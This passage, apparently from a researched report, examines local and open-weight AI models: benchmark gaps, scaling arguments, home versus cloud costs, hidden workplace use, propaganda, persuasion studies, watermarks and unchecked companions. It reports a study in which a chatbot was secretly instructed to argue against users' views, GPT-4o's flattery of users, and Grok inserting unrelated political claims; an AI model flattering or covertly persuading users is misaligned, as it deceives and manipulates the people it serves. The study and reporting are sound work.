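In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index. It draws 60% of the score from tests whose questions or answers are private, and includes more realistic work, such as changes to software that a project's maintainer would accept. Qwen3.8 27B has 20 points on a slightly updated form of this version, while the leader at the launch, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. The scales differ, so the scores should not be subtracted, but a model that had been close behind the frontier now looked far behind it. The gap between the leader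 and the best of the larger open models also widened, from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that the best models people could already download had 32 points.

This is partly because developers can practise for a public test. Cloutier and colleagues describe how a developer can build training exercises that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, they add, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own set of benchmarks. But Artificial Analysis made its tests private and changed the kind of work in them at the same time, so the October drop doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from practice.

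Small models also know fewer facts. Qwen3.5 27B equals GPT-5 at the medium setting on the overall index, but on a test that rewards correct answers and penalises made-up ones, it scored −42 in April, while GPT-5 scored −10. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that extra reasoning cannot close this gap, because recall depends on the number of parameters. Letting the model search the web would help, but users would lose some of the privacy and independence that draw people to local AI.

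Errors also accumulate over long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and neither corrects its mistakes. They score almost the same on a test of single steps. On a task with 50 steps, the first finishes without an error 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and the second 22% (0.97⁵⁰). Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller, but a benchmark of short questions will still understate it.

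Finally, people often run a different version of a model at home from the one that was tested. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using Qwen models in a small software business. Ellis bought a workstation card with three times the memory of an RTX 5090 and says it paid for itself within two or three months. He still can't trust the model unsupervised, because it sometimes invents things or repeats itself in endless loops, most often when he compresses it enough to fit a gaming card. This is one person's experience, but an endless loop ruins an overnight job even though it hardly matters in a chat.

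Some results, however, show that open models are good at more than exams. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at the medium setting on Artificial Analysis' agent tasks in April, by 55 points to 46. In the private test of software changes, 杨 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 28% of tasks, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon on 25.7%. But there is still little evidence that a home-sized model can do long, unsupervised work as well as a year-old frontier model.

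### Diminishing returns and "meek" models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep spending more. "Meek" models are ones that people train or run on a small budget. The argument starts from a scaling law:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much compute is used. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each successive increase lowers the loss by a smaller amount.

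The paper's example begins with two developers who each spend $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Together these multiply the small developer's effective compute by 3.92 a year. The leader gets the same improvements and also increases its budget 3.57-fold every year. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

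| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's loss | Small developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.265 | 2.388 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 1.917 | 2.119 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.810 | 1.995 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.714 | 1.802 | 0.088 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, although by the tenth year the leader is spending 336,000 times as much. With an older estimate of the exponent (0.057 instead of 0.155), the peak comes after about ten years.

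Most people at home run models that somebody else trained, a case Gundlach and colleagues treat separately. They assume that each year, a user with a fixed budget per token can run a model with nine times as many effective parameters. Researchers at RAND found a similar trend, in which the model size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year. Under the ninefold assumption, the gap closes much faster, because a model with ten times the parameters corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute.

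Their evidence for this is mixed. Cheap models had been converging with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, but scores on any such test bunch together near the maximum. When they compared models by number of parameters, which is closer to what limits a home computer, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

Models with a small gap in loss can also differ greatly in ability. Only a tiny share of text involves arithmetic, so learning to add barely improves a model's average prediction. A slight advantage may also decide a contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender. Gundlach and colleagues accept both points, and they are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn from trial and error or from AI-generated text, which is how developers now train agents.

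Newer evidence is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the formula, the leader's loss above the floor shrinks by a third each year, so each year's improvement should be a third smaller than the last. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

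This challenges the assumption that everybody gets better methods at the same rate. It is still consistent with diminishing returns from computation alone, since OpenAI may have found better methods. If OpenAI can keep them secret, the small developer in the table falls further behind than the formula predicts, at least until others rediscover or copy them. The data cover only one company and one kind of text, which is too little to determine how long that would take.

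### More people reach a given level, and leaders move on

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed to train a model to any given level. A startup with $1 million can now train a model that used to cost $2 million, so more developers can reach that level. This is the access effect. A company with $1 billion can also train a model that would have cost $2 billion, and that model may have abilities that no earlier model had. This is the performance effect. The paper concludes that the biggest spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

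They are less confident than Gundlach and colleagues that the leaders' advantage will shrink. The two groups disagree about how much the extra computation improves ability, and the METR figures suggest that the leaders can still gain a good deal from it. But both expect any fixed level of ability to spread, as Toner does.

### A constant lag with a growing gap

When AI progress speeds up, the gap in ability between home computers and the best AI can grow even if home computers take no longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration around April 2024.

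Suppose the frontier gains 8 points a year and home computers are always one year behind, so the gap is 8 points. If progress becomes 90% faster, the frontier gains about 15 points a year, and the gap grows to about 15 points even though home computers still reach each level one year after the frontier.

If a model becomes dangerous at 30 points above today's frontier, then at the slower pace the frontier gets there in three years and nine months, and home computers a year later. At the faster pace, the frontier gets there in about two years and home computers in three. Faster progress therefore still leaves one year to prepare after the frontier becomes dangerous, but nearly halves the time before that year begins. The home lag might be longer, though, for a danger that depends on knowing many facts, because small models are worst at those.

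## Effects on work and markets

Most of AI's effects on jobs and businesses are the same whether the model runs in a data centre or on a personal device. The differences are in what each extra use costs, who gets paid for it, and who can see it happen. Users of a local model still pay for the machine and its electricity, although nobody bills them for each question and people often call the model free.

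### A million tokens at home and in the cloud

Suppose an RTX 5090 graphics card generates 100 tokens per second and draws its maximum of 575 watts. Generating a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) would take about 2.8 hours and use 1.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh). US households paid an average of 18.16 cents per kWh in August, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), so the electricity would cost about $0.29.

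The speed depends heavily on the software. Database Mart's *RTX 5090 Ollama Benchmark* recorded about 45 tokens per second for a 32-billion-parameter model in Ollama, the home app. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* lists 80.6 tokens per second for a slightly smaller model, or 155.8 with a "drafter", a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for the large one to check at once.

| Set-up on one RTX 5090 | Tokens/s | Hours per million tokens | Electricity at 575 W |
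|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, Ollama (Database Mart) | 45.5 | 6.1 | $0.64 |
| 27 billion (Hugging Face) | 80.6 | 3.4 | $0.36 |
| Round figure used above | 100 | 2.8 | $0.29 |
| 27 billion with drafter (Hugging Face) | 155.8 | 1.8 | $0.19 |

The true cost may be lower. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) measured the card at 309 to 390 watts while it ran a model with 8 billion parameters, though the rest of the computer also uses some power.

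Cloud providers charge several times what the electricity costs. *Qwen3.6 27B*, a page on the cloud model marketplace OpenRouter, lists an earlier Qwen model of the same size at $2 per million tokens written and $0.25 per million read. Some providers there charge $3.20 and $0.32.

But the card costs $2,500. At a saving of $1.71 per million tokens generated, it pays for itself after about 1.5 billion tokens. That takes under six months if the card runs constantly, four years at a million tokens a day, and 200 years at 20,000 a day, which is already a lot of chat.

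Knoop and Holtmann got similar results when they compared a $2,000 card with GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. The card paid for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but took 24 years at a million a day. They assumed the model wrote half of those tokens, which is 15 million a day in the first case. A card writing 100 tokens per second for one person can't produce that many in a day, so the 292-day figure applies to a machine that a whole office shares.

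The result also depends on how the cloud provider charges, since flat subscriptions are much harder to undercut than per-token prices. *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026), an AI-written article, describes one owner's home server with two RTX 5090s that reads 224 million tokens a day and writes 2.25 million. Its electricity costs about $11 a month, and the same work on a subscription would cost an estimated $30, so the $6,000 to $8,000 machine would take 25 to 33 years to pay for itself. At OpenRouter's listed prices, the same work would cost at least $15 a day, even if the 182 million tokens of repeated text were free, and the machine would pay for itself in 14 to 18 months. The owner keeps the machine for privacy and control anyway.

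### Why data centres can charge so little

An expensive chip gives a single user almost no extra speed. In Database Mart's test, Nvidia's H100, which costs over $25,000, ran the 32-billion-parameter model at the same speed as the RTX 5090. Expensive chips save money by processing many users' requests together in batches.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a Stanford-led study by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, measured how processing requests together affects energy use on Nvidia's B200 chip. The chip drew 255 watts when processing one request at a time and 883 watts when processing 64 at once. Each request took longer in the larger batch, but the energy per answer from an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 6,449 joules to 548.

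In large-scale tests with up to 5,120 simultaneous requests, vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, reached 25,000 tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on Nvidia's GB300 system at about $0.01 per million tokens. Both figures probably include input tokens, which cost less to process than output tokens, so they can't be compared directly with the $0.29 for electricity at home. Still, they suggest that cloud prices could fall a long way before providers lost money.

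Running AI locally is still the better choice in some common situations. Someone who already owns a graphics card for gaming pays only for the electricity. A clinic that isn't allowed to send its records to an outside company can't use a cloud service for them, even a cheap one. A business may also want a model that keeps working during cloud outages. On one morning in early September, services from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google all had problems within a few hours of each other.

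Steady use also helps a graphics card pay for itself sooner. The monthly capacities in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) work out to 176 hours of use, or ordinary office hours. Running for that long at 100 tokens per second, a card would generate 63 million tokens a month and save $108, so it would pay for itself in just under two years.

This leaves out the time people spend waiting. The agent tasks described in the last section cost $3.53 each in the cloud and took at least an hour longer at home. If an employee sits idle for that hour, the employer loses far more than $3.53. Local AI therefore makes the most sense for jobs that can run overnight, or for short questions where the delay is small.

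### How many everyday questions a local model can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* is the largest attempt to measure this. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues gave about a million single questions to more than 20 local models. Half were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. The researchers checked answers to the other questions against known solutions.

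The headline result, 88.7%, is the share of questions that at least one of the 20 or more local models answered correctly. The 71.3% given in the last section is the score of the best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The lower figure better reflects what someone would experience at home, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. Trying many models also makes it more likely that one will be right by luck. Some of the questions had ten possible answers, and if 20 models guessed at random on one of these, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The actual effect is smaller, because real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes. But according to the study, this kind of selection explains why the local group beat three frontier models on its reasoning tests.

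The device also limits which models a person can run. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB of memory, which fits on an expensive Mac but not on a gaming graphics card. Qwen3-32B, which does fit on a gaming card at 4 bits, answered about 70% of the questions correctly. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 38% of a smaller set correctly and took 37 seconds per answer.

The best local model succeeded on about 89% of the ChatGPT prompts but only about two-thirds of the general reasoning problems. The researchers also ran a small check on 245 multi-step tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, a large open-weight model, did nearly as well on a Mac as on eight data-centre chips, but took eleven times as long. It completed 37.5% of the terminal tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on the chips. Both machines ran the same model, so this is not evidence that local agents can match the best closed ones.

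In their later update, *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026) write that local models can now handle nearly all chat and simple look-ups, while coding and web browser tasks still favour the cloud. They repeat the 2025 percentages and give no new ones. They also develop software for local AI, and they prefer a future in which the user's machine does the easy work and the cloud does the rest.

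The researchers simulated a day of 80.2 million questions to estimate the savings from splitting work between local and cloud models. A program that chose correctly between the two 80% of the time cut costs by 59% compared with sending everything to Qwen3-235B. According to the paper, most of this saving came from using smaller models, not from better hardware at home. A cloud company could run the same small models in batches and save as much or more. The study is therefore strong evidence that many questions don't need a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that they should be answered on personal devices instead of in data centres.

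### Pressure on AI companies and their data centres

Some commentators think the shift to AI on personal devices could end the AI boom. *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a blog post that relies heavily on the Stanford study, cites an estimate that AI companies need about $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 to justify their planned spending. It predicts that nearly all everyday use of AI will move to local machines, leaving the big data centres for training and for a few very expensive models.

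An AI company signs a contract for computing power years before the data centre is ready, and starts paying on delivery, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to the post, $852 billion is due in 2027 and 2028, against current revenue of perhaps $100 billion a year, though these totals are second-hand and partly guesswork. The post argues that if cheap models pull prices down just as those payments begin, the companies may be unable to pay, and the data-centre owners who borrowed against the contracts would be in trouble too. S&P Global Ratings, which grades companies' debt, also lists the narrowing gap between open and closed models among the threats to the biggest AI spenders.

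Closed models' share of queries on OpenRouter fell from three-fifths at the start of 2026 to a quarter by September, according to Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times*, whom the post quotes. This is evidence of pressure on closed models, but OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and its customers like to shop around. Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly over the same period.

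Nangle also separates lost sales for AI companies from lower demand for data centres, a distinction the blog post's conclusion needs. When a customer switches from Claude to a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, Anthropic loses a sale, but the new model still runs in a data centre. Only a switch to a model on the customer's own machine reduces demand for data centres, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

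Moving most requests from the cloud to personal devices might move a much smaller share of the computation, because the easy work that suits local models also needs the least computation. For example, a cloud service might receive 1,000 requests, of which 990 are chats that use 500 tokens each and ten are agent tasks that use 110,000 each, like those in the last section. If every chat moved to a laptop, the service would lose 99% of its requests but only 31% of its tokens.

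Cloud prices are falling too, which weakens the case for buying a machine. In September, DeepSeek launched a model with rates as low as a fraction of a cent per million tokens, far below the cost of the electricity needed to process them at home. The lowest rates usually apply to text the service has already processed. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax, two other companies that publish open weights, fell more than 8%. So far, data centres seem to be competing on price with each other more than with laptops.

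### Small firms and poorer countries

Knoop and Holtmann found that a $500 graphics card running an 8-billion-parameter model could serve 16 people at once, each at about 23 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a small firm's internal chatbot. Cersosimo argues that an ordinary institution needs only to pick one narrow job, write a test for it, and retrain whichever free model does best, rather than match a frontier model's breadth. That seems right for sorting and labelling, though Cersosimo's test used only multiple-choice questions.

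More ambitious projects are still expensive. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, built its own model on top of Alibaba's Qwen to rely less on companies such as Anthropic. Qwen's weights are free, so the company didn't have to pay to train a model from scratch, but it still spent about $40 million over two years on staff and computing. The final training run cost only $450,000.

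Poorer countries could benefit in the same way, but the evidence is thin. Local users have to buy the hardware first, while cloud customers can spend a few cents at a time. At OpenRouter's price, $500 would pay for 250 million tokens. Local AI is cheap for people who already own a good enough device, but most people in poorer countries would have to use a phone, which runs only the weakest models.

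Ahn expects AI to follow the personal computer, which moved computing away from central mainframes and created new industries. Ahn bases this forecast on analogy and offers no data for it. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues draw the same comparison, adding that PCs spread once they were good enough for what people needed, without having to outperform mainframes. Local AI may spread in the same way despite data centres' cost advantage.

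### Models an employer cannot see

Many companies control the use of AI by blocking or recording network traffic to services like ChatGPT, so their security teams can see when an employee sends out a confidential file. OODA Loop's *Your developers are already running AI locally* warns that this fails when staff run a downloaded model offline, because there is no traffic to inspect.

Employees have reasons to use local AI models at work without telling their employers. *Small Is Beautiful* notes that companies have been strictly limiting what staff may spend on AI, and a local model has no usage fees. An employee who finishes a report in half the time can also keep the time saved if the boss doesn't know how the report was written.

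A hidden local model is safer for the employer than a hidden cloud account in one way, because files never leave the laptop. The remaining danger is that nobody has checked the model or its work. A programmer might paste in flawed code, or a firm might depend for months on a model whose licence forbids commercial use. An employer that manages its staff's laptops can search them for very large files and unfamiliar programs, but it can't search employees' own computers.

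How common this is remains unknown. OODA Loop gives no figures, and the survey of forbidden AI use mentioned earlier was about public tools.

### Jobs

The 2026 evidence on AI and jobs is mixed and covers all kinds of AI. In August, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in the total number of jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

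No study has yet isolated the effects of local AI on work and markets, and such a study would be difficult. Researchers often learn who uses AI from providers' records, which don't include models running offline. Employees who hide their use of a model from their employer may not report it in a survey either.

Local AI probably adds little to the incentive to replace workers. If a cloud agent can do an hour's work for $3.53, it is already far cheaper than a person, and cutting the cost to a few cents of electricity hardly changes an employer's decision. The agent's ability to do the work matters much more, and cloud models are more capable. The exception is work that employers have kept away from AI because the data are too sensitive to send out, such as some medical and legal paperwork. A good enough local model would expose those jobs to automation for the first time.

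## Effects on what people read, see and believe

A propagandist can use a downloaded model to write in private, but still has to reach an audience by posting on social media, building websites or paying influencers. Other people can notice and stop those activities. Local AI also affects what people read in private, because nobody else checks the output of a model running on someone's own laptop.

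### What AI companies see, and what they miss

Much of what the public knows about AI propaganda comes from the companies whose models the propagandists used. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024, and had disrupted and described more than 40 networks by the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These networks included scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine cases in which groups had created hundreds of social media accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people. Platforms can detect such accounts once their posts circulate, but Anthropic says it may see the activity on Claude "while the operation is still being built" (quoted by WDBO).

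Propagandists also tell chatbots things they would never publish. Russian operatives running a campaign in Latin America used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these updates contained information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The operatives had also set up a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) adds in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who was behind it, so their published work would have given investigators few clues.

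Private models leave no records for AI companies to examine, so *AI propaganda factories*, published in the newsletter TechLetters, predicts that serious propaganda operators will use local models and that company reports will miss the most important activity.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. According to another of the user's reports, police teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own systems, though OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI learned about the operation only because this user asked ChatGPT for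 help with the paperwork.

Investigators do have other methods. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 fake websites in under nine months. The company thinks the network probably used uncensored versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. Some articles still contained text the model had generated about its instructions. The network's operator, John Mark Dougan, gave a television interview in which a screen showed code calling Ollama.

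In another case, leaked documents suggested that the Chinese company GoLaxy had used DeepSeek's open reasoning model to create fake personas, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Such evidence often emerges late and depends on someone making a mistake. Company reports also cannot show how many campaigns have moved to local models.

### How persuasive a home-sized model can be

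Small models can already write passable propaganda, though changing people's minds with it is harder. Sokhansanj cites a study in which older local models, including Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2, wrote election disinformation that was indistinguishable from human writing more than half the time.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved final ratings by about 6 points compared with a control group.

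Researchers tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. Retraining them on about 9,000 successful conversations increased their persuasive effect by only 0.26 points on average, which could be chance. In the other method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small Llama's effect to about 9 points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

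The set-up was not fully local, however, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's service. Retraining on good examples, the easiest method to copy at home, hardly worked. A well-funded group could probably train an open-weight model to pick the replies, but it would need many conversations that recorded how people's opinions changed.

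Telling a model to use facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible, and anyone can type that instruction at home. Model size had a modest effect, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. Meta used about 50 times as much compute to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama as its 8-billion-parameter one, which would add less than 3 points by that trend.

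More recent models can be more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash bonuses, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

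All the AI persuaders in those contests were closed cloud models, so the results do not directly apply to models running on home computers. But much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

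A gaming card that generates 100 tokens per second could write 294 words in about four seconds, so a home model would keep most of that advantage. Small models store fewer facts, but this may not make them much less persuasive, because the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A good home model could therefore probably argue more persuasively than most people, though these experiments did not test one.

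When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The people in those experiments were paid to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of slipping arguments into ordinary chatbot use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks to become familiar with it.

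For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. On a broader three-question scale, the effect was tiny but just reached statistical significance. The single open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points.

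One reason for the difference is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. The researchers had picked the topic because it relates to jobs and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested questions to prompt more discussion. Even so, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never saw the argument. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose earlier chats had offered more openings saw the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but their views did not shift any more.

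Users also noticed. Those with the secretly instructed chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

The chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, and DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model too large for an ordinary home computer. The shortage of openings should still apply to smaller models, because it comes from what people choose to talk about. The experiment is weaker evidence about a developer that trains a slant into a model's weights, because Velez and colleagues used only a written instruction and deliberately kept it restrained.

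### Reaching an audience

A home computer can write far more persuasive text than its owner can get people to read. In the contests with debaters, a typical conversation had six turns, so the AI wrote about 1,760 words. A graphics card generating 100 tokens per second could write that in 24 seconds, or its side of about 3,600 such conversations in a day. Finding 3,600 people a day willing to discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes would be much harder.

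Propaganda posts also often get little attention. OpenAI found that a Russian propagandist had used one prompt to generate six tweets, which six different accounts posted. Views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on an account with more than 600,000. The Chinese police user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the Takaichi campaign within days.

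The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes how a Russia-linked group used ChatGPT to build a convincing research institute, but its posts also reached few people.

CopyCop has done better. Recorded Future says the network's stories regularly get a lot of attention and have entered mainstream political debate. But CopyCop relies on pro-Russian influencers to spread them. Of 35 American-themed sites it had recently set up, 29 had only republished other outlets' news. The AI-written articles mainly make the sites look real until the network has a fabricated story to plant.

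AI makes this filler easier to produce. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russia-linked site that adopted GPT-3. According to Sokhansanj, the site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day, and they were as persuasive as before. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it unsettled whether such campaigns change public opinion.

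Distribution is therefore the best point of control. Social media companies can limit new accounts and remove coordinated networks, and web hosts can take down sites that impersonate real newspapers. These measures work whichever model wrote the text. For example, OpenAI's investigators found five Bluesky accounts impersonating the same Chinese dissident, all created on the same day. That pattern would have been just as visible if a local model had written the posts.

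This control has gaps. A model can word every post differently, so searching for repeated text becomes less useful. Platforms cannot read encrypted group chats, and some may not want to spend money on enforcement. Velez and colleagues also point out that small effects can matter when an election is close.

### Marking fakes and signing originals

A watermark is a hidden signal that shows a text or image came from AI. In one common design for text, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the possible next tokens in half, into "green" and "red". It then slightly raises the scores of the green ones before choosing. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. The probability that ordinary text would contain 140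 or more is less than one in ten million.

Watermarking text works for a cloud service because the company runs the program that chooses the tokens. On a personal device, the user runs that program and can pick one that leaves out the watermark. The same problem arose with images in 2022, when the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion published code that added an invisible watermark, but users could delete that step. A developer can try to train a watermark into the weights, but the user can retrain the model or have another model reword its output.

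Watermarks can still label the work of people who don't mind them. But propagandists, fraudsters and makers of sexual abuse images have the strongest reasons to remove watermarks, so the absence of one is no evidence that something is real.

Signing authentic material works without the forger's cooperation. The camera or newsroom computes a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single pixel of the file, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. C2PA, an industry standard, also lets editing programs add a signed record of changes. Someone who fakes a news photograph on a powerful home computer still cannot forge a newspaper's signature without stealing its key. Signing also helps rebut a politician who dismisses a real recording as fake.

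A signature shows where a file came from, but not that its content is true. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a fake displayed on a screen. Websites often strip out the signature when users upload a picture, and most genuine pictures have never had one, so people cannot treat everything unsigned as false. Someone filming police violence may also prefer not to sign the video, in case the signature helps the police identify the camera. Signing is most useful for organisations that want people to be able to check their work, such as newspapers and election offices.

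### Slant that comes with the download

A developer decides which texts a model learns from and how it should answer, and the effects of those choices stay in the weights when someone downloads the model. Chinese models are the best-known case. Many either refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or repeat the government's position on them. Running such a model offline keeps the conversation private but does not remove the slant.

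The owner can try to remove a model's slant by retraining it. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China and published the result. Retraining can also add a slant. Dougan, who complained that Western models were biased, asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to retrain a Llama model "from the Russian perspective". Most users won't retrain their models and will get whatever the developer chose.

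Cloud models can have a slant too, and their providers can change it without warning. Velez and colleagues give the example of xAI's Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A downloaded model's slant is easier to study, because researchers can test one copy thoroughly and their findings apply to every identical copy.

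Omissions are harder to notice than refusals. A student who has never heard of an event won't ask about it, and may accept a history of the period that leaves it out. Velez and colleagues' hidden arguments had a small effect, but this is only partly reassuring here, because the student has asked for the account and is likely to read all of it.

### Companions that nobody checks

Some people use AI as a friend, partner or therapist. Running the model locally keeps these conversations private and prevents a company from changing the companion's personality. In 2023, the developer of the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play, and many users felt they had lost a partner.

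Providers also cannot monitor or withdraw a model that runs independently on someone's own device. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users excessively and agreed with them too readily. A downloaded model with the same fault would stay on people's computers until they replaced it, and those who enjoyed the flattery would have little reason to do so. Owners can also choose or retrain a model so that it never disagrees with them. If an owner becomes delusional or suicidal, no provider can notice, adjust the model or suggest a crisis line.

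It is hard to say how much protection users lose by running AI companions locally, because cloud providers also miss people in danger. Some users may tell a private model things they would never tell a company. Local companions probably affect few people so far, since cloud apps are easier to use, but those few may include people who chose local AI because a cloud service had refused their requests.

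### Looking things up without the internet

A downloaded model can explain a medical leaflet or a point of law in plain language to someone who lives under censorship or far from a reliable internet connection. Sokhansanj lists getting around firewalls among the benefits of local AI. But small models, especially those that fit on a phone, are least reliable on questions of fact, and a user without the internet has fewer ways to catch a mistake.

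A stored reference work solves much of this problem. The free program Kiwix opens a copy of Wikipedia offline, and the English edition with pictures takes up roughly 100 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. Software can search that copy for relevant passages and give them to the model with the question, so the model summarises a text instead of relying on its memory. The user can then check the answer against the passage. The stored copy also helps against a developer's omissions, because the user can read the article on a censored event even if the model omits the subject. However, the copy goes out of date, and people have to download it before the connection fails.

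## Whether a capable model at home leads to serious harm

A model on someone's own computer does serious harm only if it is good enough to help with a crime, a criminal can run it, and the crime succeeds against a real victim. Evidence for one condition is often weak evidence for the others. The downloadable models that are best at hacking need a server. Models that run at home mostly help with crimes that were already common without AI, such as fraud. The main exception is AI-generated sexual images of real people, for which all three conditions have held for years.

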